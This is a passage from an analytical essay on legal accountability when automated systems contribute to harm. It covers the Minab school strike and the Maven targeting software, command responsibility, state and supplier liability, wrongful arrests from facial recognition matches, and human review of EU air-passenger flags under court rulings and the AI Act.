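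Legal responsibility for the Minab strike depends on which version of the law applies. Orenstein thought the evidence fell well short of the Rome Statute's standard, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. According to a statement in Just Security, the strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. In *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school*, Amnesty International considers the strike grossly negligent if the attackers failed to identify the school. If they knew a school was there and still attacked during school hours without warning, Amnesty considers the attack reckless and indiscriminate, and says investigators should examine it as a war crime.

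The United Nations mission alleged the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which exists in customary law but does not appear under that name in the Rome Statute. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the investigators concluded that American forces had acted recklessly. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that they wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

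The claim that officials ignored software warnings about old intelligence appeared four months after Orenstein wrote, and it could change this analysis more than any other reported fact. Ignoring a general reminder that many records were old would support a finding of negligence, but if an identifiable person read and dismissed an alert about this particular building, that would be evidence of recklessness. Without such evidence, the case against any individual for a war crime looks weak, and it might remain weak under the Rome Statute's test even if the evidence exists.

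#### How AI weakens proof of knowledge

In criminal law, a court cannot convict a person by combining what several people knew. If an analyst knew that a building was a school, and a commander who did not know this intended to hit it, neither had both the knowledge and the intent. Large organisations divide information this way without AI, but an AI targeting system adds databases, vendors and displays between the person who knows and the person who decides.

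Trust in software can also remove the awareness of risk that recklessness requires. Suppose two officers approve the same wrong target, which the software rates as 94 per cent certain to be military. One doubts the figure but approves anyway, while the other, who was poorly trained, believes it completely. The first is closer to recklessness, although the second is the more dangerous reviewer. Automation bias may therefore be a defence for the individual, even if it counts heavily against whoever arranged the training.

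#### Whether a court could hear the case

The ICC does not currently have jurisdiction over Minab because neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, the legal scholar Heidi Matthews told the Tehran Times in *AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war*. Iran's vice-president for legal affairs has said that the government is considering turning to the court, according to Sputnik. A state outside the Statute can accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but it cannot limit the declaration to its enemy's crimes. Iran has reason to hesitate, since the same United Nations mission accused its authorities of crimes against humanity for their treatment of protesters.

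American prosecutors could act without the ICC. The federal war crimes statute covers murder and intentionally causing serious injury, but Orenstein notes that it excludes collateral damage and deaths in a lawful attack. The statute also lets the secretaries of defence and state comment on a prosecution.

### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is criminally responsible only if forces under his effective control committed a crime within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction because he failed to control them properly. The article also requires that he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or were about to, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, punish it or refer it to the authorities.

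Orenstein doubts that Article 28 applies to Minab, and he describes its test as knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information. The Statute uses that test for civilian superiors, but for military commanders "should have known" is enough. Article 28 is therefore somewhat easier to apply to a general than he suggests, but not to a defence secretary. His conclusion still seems right for another reason. If everyone below the commander made an innocent error, no subordinate committed a crime, and the commander's own carelessness cannot substitute for one.

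The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) first argues that command responsibility fails for these weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later proposes applying it to commanders who use a system they should have known was defective. The first argument is more faithful to the text of Article 28 of the Rome Statute. A weapon can't form an intent, commit a war crime or face the punishment that the commander is supposed to impose. If a commander launches a drone knowing that it will attack civilians, he commits a crime himself, and the prosecutor does not need Article 28 to charge him.

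Replacing people with weapons may limit the use of command responsibility, which depends on a subordinate's crime. A commander who should have known that his pilots were deliberately attacking civilian trucks can be held criminally responsible for their crimes. If he instead sends drones that attack the trucks because of a software fault he should have known about but did not, no subordinate has committed a crime. The prosecutor would have to prove the commander's own intent and knowledge.

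### Military discipline for negligence

Orenstein considers American military law the more realistic route. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor has to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that the accused meant to hit a school. In its basic negligent form, the offence carries at most three months' confinement, and most commanders would probably use a reprimand or removal from post instead.

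Orenstein thinks a court martial could follow if investigators can trace the failure to update the school's record to one person, but that would be hard in the Minab case. The analyst recorded the change in 2019, the later reviewers may not have had a duty to correct the database, and the officers who managed it may have had no way to find every outdated entry. A prosecutor would need the written description of each job before deciding whether anyone had neglected it.

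Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover civilian analysts, officials who bought the software, or a supplier's engineers. This limit matters more as armed forces rely on AI, because civilians do much of the work that determines how the system behaves. The officer who approves the target is in uniform and can still be punished. A disciplinary system that can punish only the last person in the process may make that person a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures they had little control over, even when everybody follows the rules.

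This route is also subject to time limits. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge such as dereliction, and commanders have two years from the offence to impose non-judicial punishment. The two-year limit for decisions made on the day of the Minab strike expires in February 2028. An allegation that an officer neglected a duty in 2019, with no later wrongdoing, is probably already too old.

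A negligence case also needs a standard of care, which is hard to set for an officer using a targeting program that its maker updates every few weeks. Armies have taught map reading for centuries and can easily say how a competent officer does it, but nobody has comparable experience of how far to trust such a program. The officer can also argue that the unit's training encouraged reliance on it.

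### Responsibility of the state

A state can be legally responsible for harm even if there is no individual culprit. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, which largely restate customary international law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A state's armed forces are part of the state, so their conduct in that capacity is attributable to it even when an officer exceeds his instructions. A responsible state owes full reparation, which may include compensation.

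When a state's own forces launch an autonomous weapon, the decision to launch it is the state's conduct, whatever the software does afterwards. The Lieber Institute article therefore seems to overstate the difficulty that arises when such a weapon acts unpredictably without specific human direction. The dispute would be over whether the state breached an obligation, especially if it had tested the weapon well and could not have foreseen the error. Minab is an easier case, since the United States fired the missiles and a breach of Article 57 would be enough to make it responsible.

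Finding a court that can hear the case is difficult. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states have consented in some form. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States there, partly under a 1955 treaty of friendship, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States has since withdrawn from that treaty. According to Sputnik, Iran says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, with some suits filed and others awaiting registration. If these are civil claims against the American government, the European courts will probably have to dismiss them. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing civil suits over Nazi war crimes. Under that ruling, a state keeps its immunity in foreign courts even when its armed forces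 commit grave crimes.

The US Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits against the government for negligence, but it excludes claims that arise abroad or from combatant activities in wartime. The United States may therefore be responsible for Minab under international law without any court being able to order it to pay.

### Suppliers

Families who can't sue a government may try the companies that built its equipment. American courts have given suppliers two main protections.

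The first comes from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water pressure. The Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

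AI makes the first condition harder to apply. The Pentagon can specify that a recognition model must identify 95 per cent of missile launchers in a test. It does not specify how the model will classify each building, because training determines this. It is unclear whether a court would regard a performance target as a reasonably precise specification. If a court would not, AI suppliers might get less protection under *Boyle* than the helicopter's manufacturer did.

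The second protection may make that question irrelevant in war. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and the companies that had built the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system, alleging among other things that the system was defective. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of both claims. It ruled that the combatant-activities exclusion protected the government because the fighting in the Persian Gulf counted as a time of war, although Congress had not declared one. The court extended the same reasoning to the companies, holding that during combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the armed forces direct authorised force. The result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

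In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), a federal appeals court in Washington applied similar reasoning to contractors whose employees had worked under military command at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. In November 2025 the Supreme Court heard *Hencely v. Fluor*, a case about whether federal law protects a contractor accused of breaking the military's instructions. The older rulings have to be read together with the decision in that case.

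Under the reasoning in *Koohi*, the families in Minab would be unlikely to win a case against Palantir even if they could prove that Maven was badly designed. The defence is reasonable in some circumstances. A company that has disclosed a fault and handed over its product does not decide which buildings to attack, and courts are poorly placed to judge naval decisions from the evidence in a product-liability case. But *Koohi* protects the supplier whether or not it gave any warning. The claim can end before the company has to explain what it knew, which leaves that question to Congress, the inspector general and the officials who manage the contract.

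### The same failures without AI

Two earlier American strikes help to separate what AI contributes from what was already missing.

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for an intelligence building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had captured. They had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and their data link failed. After the aircraft moved to avoid a suspected missile, its targeting system directed them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. They reported its coordinates to headquarters, where nobody recognised them as the hospital's. The gunship kept firing after the charity telephoned American officers.

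The military's redacted report, published in April 2016, found that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but concluded that no war crime had occurred because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands, removal from command and retraining. No one faced a criminal charge. *Two Calls from Kunduz* (2019) criticises the military for relying almost wholly on the absence of intent and for having a simplistic understanding of intent.

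Accountability was weaker after the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Operators had followed an aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours and interpreted ordinary stops and water containers as preparations for a bombing. A child was visible in the video two minutes before impact. The Pentagon defended the strike at first but admitted the mistake 19 days later, after *The New York Times* had challenged its account. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law and no negligence. In December the defence secretary accepted his commanders' recommendation not to discipline anyone.

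Neither mistake required AI, although Kunduz involved a lot of faulty equipment. In both cases, people were wrong about a target, and several of them missed chances to correct the error. The military's lawyers and investigators also treated the lack of intent as the main reason not to prosecute in both cases. Most of the legal deficit at Minab therefore comes from rules that already existed. Even if nobody had used Maven, those rules would have protected an analyst who forgot to update a record and an officer who believed it.

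The cases also differ in how much the military disclosed and how soon, which has little to do with AI. After Kunduz, the military published its account within seven months and told the public how many people it had punished. After Kabul, it published its main findings in just over two months. After nine months, it has published no findings on Minab. The response to Kunduz in particular met more of the conditions of accountability, although the actor and the forum belonged to the same institution.

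Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, think the word "mistake" helps people keep shifting responsibility to one another. An official who prepares a target file can blame a commander's pressure for an unrealistic casualty estimate. The commander can say he relied on information that seemed good, and everyone can blame the intelligence. Hathaway and Khan propose legal responsibility for recklessness, as well as reforms to the system that produces the errors. A Lawfare article on the Minab strike similarly argues that calling it a mistake does not excuse a failure to keep lists of protected places up to date.

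### Heller and Bo on the accountability gap

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that if the law already excuses most honest errors by soldiers, it may seem unfair to object when it excuses errors involving machines. Bo (2025) describes this argument and responds to it in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

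Heller compares autonomous weapons with two familiar cases: a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or a soldier fires at a vehicle he honestly mistakes for an enemy tank. In both cases, criminal law does not punish people who had no reason to suspect the error. Heller argues that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons should worry people only if it is larger than the one that exists when states use human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because soldiers are subject to fear, anger and cognitive bias, and he thinks machines will eventually misidentify fewer targets.

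Bo accepts that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable, because its causes include two things that could change: laws that mostly criminalise intended harm, and governments' unwillingness to pursue unintended harm. She also rejects the comparison between human and machine error. Armed forces mostly combine people with software, so a person's mistake may come from a bad display, and a machine's from data that a person labelled badly. Some human errors are "forced", meaning that the system made them practically unavoidable. Bo also asks what benchmark Heller could use, since nobody publishes reliable error rates for human targeting and states have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful.

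Her own proposals concern the elements of the crime. As people shift from targeting to supervising, she expects prosecutions to concentrate on omissions, such as failing to stop an attack. Courts would then ask whether the supervisor could foresee and understand the risk, rather than whether the supervisor intended to kill civilians. Causation would also depend on what the developer and user could foresee. She warns that courts may copy civilian aviation cases and blame the nearest operator.

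Heller's reply to the claim that AI creates the accountability gap is the stronger argument. The Kunduz and Kabul strikes are close to the human mistakes he describes, and neither led to a prosecution. His comparison is less convincing as reassurance, because it considers each strike separately. Suppose people check 50 targets a day and get 10 per cent of them wrong, causing five wrong strikes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets a day, there will be 50 wrong strikes. Each error might be as excusable as before, but ten times as many families would have nobody to hold responsible.

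Bo is right that the present law is a choice. The Kunduz case supports her, because the military found violations and disciplined people without having to prove intent. The risk of her alternative, a broad crime of failing to supervise, is that it would be easiest to prove against the junior officer whose name appears on the approval. It would be fair only if the prosecutor first had to prove that the officer could have prevented the error, and if the same offence applied to senior officials who knowingly made the officer's job impossible.

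### Compensation without proof of fault

In *War Torts* (2022), Rebecca Crootof points out that international law requires states to make reparation only for wrongful acts, so civilians harmed in a lawful attack, such as a careful, proportionate strike, have no individual remedy. She proposes an international system under which states would pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the act was lawful. A claimant would need to show that a state's operation caused the injury, but not that a particular person was negligent or that the software was defective.

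Requiring states to pay for every error would remove most of the problems that AI creates for proof, and might also make states take more care. A family in Minab could not discover what an officer saw on a classified screen, but it could show that an American missile hit the school. At present, the United States makes condolence payments when it chooses, without accepting legal liability. After Kunduz it paid about $6,000 for each person killed. Under the 1996 settlement over the Iranian airliner, families received $300,000 for a victim who had earned wages and $150,000 for one who had not. At the Kunduz rate, the deaths at Minab would cost less than $1 million, while a single Tomahawk missile costs about $2 million, so liability at that rate would hardly persuade anyone to delay an attack.

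States would still have to agree to the proposal and accept a tribunal that can decide claims. The countries that conduct the most strikes have the least reason to do either. Claimants may also struggle to prove which of several armies destroyed a house, and a government could exploit that uncertainty. Some critics would worry that a fixed payment puts a price on killing civilians. This objection is serious if payment replaces criminal law, but much less so if prosecutors can still act on evidence from the claim.

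Compensation also does not require anyone to explain the error. A tribunal that pays without asking about fault may never learn that a database was seven years out of date, leaving other schools in danger. A better scheme would pay families promptly on proof of causation and send every case to a separate inquiry with access to the records. Countries could start with their own forces. The United States, for example, could create a statutory right to compensation without waiting for a treaty, so families would no longer depend on an official's generosity.

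### Records an investigator needs

Most of these routes depend on records that only the armed force or its supplier holds. Which records are useful depends on the fact in dispute.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Could staff have checked the building? | The target file, with the date and source of each entry, and a list of other images and databases available that week |
| Did anyone know of the risk? | Each alert, with the time, the user who saw it and what that user did next |
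| Had commanders heard about similar errors? | Reports of earlier misidentifications and the names of those who received them |
| Was reliance on the software careless? | The manual, training material and orders in force on the day |
| Could someone have stopped the attack? | Times of launch and impact, incoming reports and any attempt at recall |
| Did the supplier disclose known faults? | The specification, test results and correspondence about defects |

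The investigator also needs the software as it was on the day. Palantir changed Maven after Minab, so running the same target through the current version would not show what the staff saw in February. The armed force should preserve the program, its settings and its data as soon as it has a credible report of civilian deaths. It need not wait for proof of a violation, because Orenstein argues that such a report already triggers the duty to investigate, and American military instructions also require reporting and investigation. Someone outside the unit should keep the copy, because the people able to alter or delete it may be under investigation themselves.

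Secrecy will limit what families and foreign courts can see, but it does not prevent a cleared inspector or judge from examining the whole file. Amnesty International wants the Minab investigation to cover how AI may have affected intelligence, targeting and precautions at each step, and wants the results made public. The contract also has to guarantee access to the supplier's logs.

Interviews need similar planning. As with the compelled testimony on Robodebt, a military inquiry may have to choose between quickly learning what went wrong and protecting a possible trial. It can do some of both if one team interviews people for safety purposes and a second team, which cannot see their answers, collects the logs and documents a court martial would need.

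## Supervisors in policing, border control and intelligence

Police and border officers rely on software much as military targeting cells do, but the people they wrongly stop usually survive and can sue. Several mistaken facial recognition matches have therefore reached American courts, and the court records show who relied on whom. Intelligence services are harder to examine because they rarely have to defend a match in open court.

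### From a face match to an arrest

A face-recognition search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software compares it with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An examiner may pick one candidate and send the name to a detective as a lead. The detective should look for other evidence before asking a prosecutor to support an arrest warrant. A judge signs the warrant if the evidence amounts to probable cause, the American standard for an arrest.

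Large databases contain many lookalikes. Suppose a face recognition program wrongly treats one stranger in a million as a good match. A search of 20 million photos would then produce about 20 innocent candidates. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, every candidate is innocent.

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A Michigan State Police examiner ran a poor still from the security video through facial recognition software, and the ninth candidate was an old licence photo of Robert Williams, who had not been at the shop. The examiner passed his name to Detroit police as a lead. A detective then showed a line-up of six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had seen the thief only in the same video.

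The line-up added almost nothing to the software's match, although it looked like a second piece of evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone else working from that video was likely to choose him over five men selected another way. The contractor was like a second reviewer who relies on the same faulty record as the first.

Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective then misled the magistrate who signed the warrant by leaving facts out of the application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The city had no policy on face recognition at the time. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Detroit police made at least two more wrongful arrests after face matches, and all three people arrested were Black, according to the ACLU of Michigan.

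### The same mistake in later cases

By September 2026, researchers knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a facial recognition match. The true number is probably higher, because defendants can challenge a face search only if the police disclose it. An ACLU lawyer says some officers deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, an article based on Fox News reporting.

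That article describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom US marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, where she says she had never been. Her complaint alleges that police searched with the photo on a fake identity card instead of the surveillance footage, and ignored her neck tattoo, which the woman in the footage did not have. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

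Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If so, the Fargo detective would struggle to argue that no reasonable officer would have noticed the problem. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, West Fargo ran the software and had received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use it. The Fargo detective therefore relied on another force's search, and West Fargo's policy forbade officers to rely on a match alone. City officials acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026, but the specific allegations against the detective remain unproven.

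Robert Dillon, a Florida man, alleges a similar chain across three agencies in his complaint. The Pinellas County sheriff ran the database, the Jacksonville sheriff's office was also involved, and a Jacksonville Beach officer applied for the warrant. Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where the crime took place, and the suspect was supposedly a regular customer there. Yet the officer allegedly treated Dillon's place on the candidate list as a near-certain identification and left out evidence that pointed away from him. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that the officer has since become a corporal.

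In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger carried several identity documents in his own name, including a licence with his photo. Officer Richard Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and use fingerprints to establish his identity. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* adds that Jager dismissed the documents because he suspected a conspiracy with someone at the state's motor vehicle department.

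At a deposition in January 2026, Jager took full responsibility for the arrest, according to Killinger's amended complaint. He deserves some of the blame because he was holding the evidence that the match was wrong. But he was a rookie, his sergeant ordered the arrest, and the city had no policy on the technology. City lawyers described the casino's software as so reliable that officers asked the casino for help identifying suspects. If the case ends with Jager's admission, the people who left him untrained will have explained very little, and he will be close to a moral crumple zone.

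### What Detroit agreed to change

Williams and Detroit settled in June 2024. Their settlement, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, assigns a duty to nearly everyone in the chain.

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search | Only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
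| Choice of a candidate | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign |
| Line-up | A supervisor must first find independent, reliable evidence against the suspect, and the witness must have seen the culprit in person |
| Arrest or warrant request | Two commanding officers must approve in writing, and evidence beyond the match and a line-up must support it |
| Prosecutor and judge | The request must include the lead report, with the probe image and its defects |

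The first rule would have barred the search that led to Williams, because shoplifting is not on the list. The report must also disclose how many other photos of the candidate the database held and when each was taken. If the software matched one old photo of a man but none of four recent ones, a judge would have reason to doubt the match.

Five officers now have to sign between the search and the arrest. The requirement for independent evidence is a better safeguard than the signatures, because all five may be judging the same resemblance. If the detective had needed phone records or a witness from the shop, he would probably have found that he had no case.

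The settlement also gives these officers someone to answer to. The department reports weekly to the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian body, and the federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Any breach of the face-recognition policy is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. Such a severe penalty could discourage colleagues from reporting a breach. The policy requires the department to keep its audit trail for only one year, but Williams sued about two years after the search.

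Detroit also agreed to audit its arrests and warrants back to 2017. If an arrest or warrant rested only on a match, or on a match and a line-up, the department must tell the prosecutor, who may then inform the defence (ACLU, 2024). The police department's own civil rights division carries out the audit, and the agreement does not require it to publish the results.

### Who has had to answer

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they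 violated a clearly established right. The ruling came early in the case, when a judge generally must assume that the plaintiff's account is true, so the detective may still win.

According to Osorio's complaint, his local police already had a policy that treated matches only as leads. The policy did not protect Osorio, but the detective now has to explain in court why he allegedly ignored it. This improves accountability, but only for some of those involved. American law gives judges and prosecutors immunity from damages for most of their work on a case. A city is liable only if its policy, its custom or a serious failure to train caused the violation. A claimant therefore usually has the simplest case against the detective.

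Compensation mostly comes from someone other than the officers involved. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city did not admit liability, and the order dismissed the claims against the detective. Lipps is seeking punitive damages from the Fargo detective personally. None of the accounts of these five cases mentions an officer losing his job over the arrest.

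Criminal courts offer another route, because a defendant can ask how the police found him. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the state to give Francisco Arteaga, a man accused of robbery, detailed information about the face-recognition search and the software used. Defendants can use this route before conviction, but only if they learn of the search and have not already pleaded guilty.

### Automated flags on air passengers

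European border and police agencies check nearly every air passenger before anyone suspects them of anything. Under the European Union's 2016 directive on passenger name records (PNR), airlines send booking data to a passenger information unit in each country. The unit's computers compare the bookings with databases of wanted people and objects, such as stolen passports. They also look for patterns, which might combine a route, a payment method and a late booking.

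A member of the unit's staff must individually review every match before the unit passes it to the police, customs or another competent authority. That authority may not rely on the automated result alone for a decision that seriously affects the passenger. It must consider the reviewer's finding and prefer it to the automated result if the two differ.

#### What the Court required of the reviewers

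A Belgian human rights group challenged its country's version of these rules in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU (2022) upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It noted that individual review in 2018 and 2019 had found that at least five of every six people the computers flagged were wrong matches. The court reasoned that, with so many errors, whether the whole system is suitable depends essentially on the human check.

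The Court therefore required each unit to give the staff who check matches clear, objective criteria for judging whether a match gives grounds for reasonable suspicion and whether it is discriminatory. The unit must document the review. Patterns must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt, and staff must revise the patterns regularly to reduce false matches.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review. A reviewer might be unable to find out why such a system had picked someone, which would make the review pointless and leave the passenger with nothing to contest in court. The wording leaves it unclear whether the ban covers a model that engineers train on past cases and then freeze. Such a model no longer changes its own criteria, but if nobody can explain its matches,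 the Court's reason for the ban applies equally.

Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, though the authority need not reveal the criteria themselves during its own procedure. If a passenger goes to court, the judges must see all the grounds and evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this seems to require agencies to notify people after a verified match, which most national laws did not expressly provide for. It also criticises the Court for never saying how many false matches would make a system disproportionate.

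#### How many flags survive

According to European Commission figures for 2019, 0.59 per cent of passengers were flagged and 0.11 per cent were passed to the authorities, or fewer than one in five of those flagged. The EDPB, the EU's board of data protection authorities, quoted the figures in a letter.

The German government publishes more recent numbers in its answers to parliamentary questions. The Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives those for 2024, and its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025.

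| Germany | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers, with frequent flyers counted repeatedly | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after human review | 89,982 (42%) | 100,406 (41%) |
| Measures against people whom officers met and identified as wanted | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests among those measures | 1,525 | 1,556 |

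German reviewers reject more than half of the cases, so they do not just approve whatever the computer sends them. They also seem to have enough time to review each case. The unit had 100 staff in 2026. If half of them reviewed matches for 220 days a year, each would handle about 22 cases a day, or one every 21 minutes. Many cases are presumably easy, since a different date of birth can show that two people only share a name.

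Patterns are the more contentious method because they can cast suspicion on someone whom no authority is looking for, but the figures contain almost no information about them. The government does not report separately how many pattern cases and how many database cases survive review. Patterns produced fewer than 2 per cent of all cases in 2025, so the overall survival rate would be about 40 per cent whether reviewers had rejected every pattern match or accepted every one.

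The answers also do not count passengers whom officers stopped by mistake, because the table of measures includes only those who turned out to be the wanted person. Most of the forwarded matches, 76,204 in 2025, concerned objects, and the government has no analysis of what came of them. A parliament would need both the number of mistaken stops and the outcomes of the object matches to judge the reviewers.

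In October 2025 Germany had 83 patterns in use, of which the federal police had requested 53, customs 27 and the Federal Criminal Police Office three. The government listed how long each had been running, and the oldest had been in use for nearly four years. The agency that requested a pattern could at least be identified and asked when it last revised the pattern and how many innocent people the pattern had flagged.

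The ruling has had uneven effects on how much data the unit handles. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that the Court cut the normal retention period from five years to six months, and Germany deleted about 586 million records on reaching that limit in 2025. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court also barred countries from processing data on all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. At the end of 2025, Germany was processing every incoming route from other EU countries and 235 outgoing ones. This may be lawful if the threat justifies it, but a court would have to examine the government's assessment to determine that.

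### Supervisors under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Many systems that police and border agencies use are in this category, such as software that identifies people at a distance by their faces. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

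Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt only where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. A legislature can therefore remove the second check for agencies whose mistakes can result in wrongful detention. Detroit's settlement, by contrast, requires two examiners and a supervisor for every lead.

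Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system performs, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An inspector could ask a police force who supervised a search and what training that person had. The six-month minimum is short for someone affected by a search, who must first find out that it took place.

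Police who search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime, and a European court would probably classify the search that led to Williams this way. Police must document each use in the case file and may not make a harmful decision based solely on the match. The word "solely" weakens this rule too, because Williams's detective had both a match and a line-up and could have argued that he complied.

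The duties for these systems were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave the EU's large border and migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they were already in service. Until the duties apply, supervisors in these agencies depend on data protection law, national police law and their own manuals. The passenger patterns may never come under the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

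#### When police and the army use the same system

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever the user is. The Act therefore does not apply to a private contractor working only for an army, but it does apply to a soldier who uses the same tool to help the police with an ordinary criminal investigation.

Suppose a company sells one face-matching program to a police force, an army and an intelligence service. The Act applies to the product because its purposes are not exclusively military, and the company must build in the means of supervision. The police must appoint trained supervisors and keep logs. The army and the intelligence service get the same buttons and displays, but the Act does not require them to put a competent person in charge of these. If an army lends the police a program it bought only for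 war, the preamble to the Act says the police's use must comply, which may be hard if the program was not designed to.

Accountability is difficult to establish when an intelligence service runs a search under the national security exclusion and sends the police a name, and an officer then stops that person at an airport. The officer can explain the stop but not how the search produced the name. The SCHUFA ruling closed a similar gap in credit scoring, but it does not help here because the GDPR does not cover national security. Agencies that want to avoid questions also have a reason to describe a shared programme as national security work, so an inspector should ask for the purpose of each search as well as the purpose of the system.

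### Intelligence and the watchlist

The handover problem predates AI. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the American no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. Everyone who consulted the list, including the airline staff and the police, was relying on the agent. He learned of his mistake only at a deposition in 2013, and a federal judge ordered the government to correct its records the following year.

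No reviewer at the airport could have caught that error by checking the match carefully, because Ibrahim was the person on the list. The mistake was in the entry, as it was at Minab. Germany's individual reviews would also miss such an error unless reviewers can question why someone is on a watchlist, as well as whether the passenger is that person.

A court eventually traced the error to one officer, although the government had repeatedly invoked secrecy. Ibrahim could pursue the case because she knew she had been stopped. A person whom an intelligence service only watches after a false match may never find out, and so cannot complain. The forum for such cases has to be a body that can open files without a complaint, such as a data protection authority, a parliamentary committee or an inspector with security clearance.

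Parliament can check information that a government keeps from the public. In its answers to parliament, the German government declined to publish which airlines were connected to its passenger system, but it deposited the list there for authorised members to read. In the same answers, it reported that the country's intelligence services made 127 requests to search stored passenger data in 2025, up from 68 in 2024, and received data in response to 77 of them. It did not include how many of those searches led to the wrong person.

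## Where the comparison between civilian and military oversight breaks down

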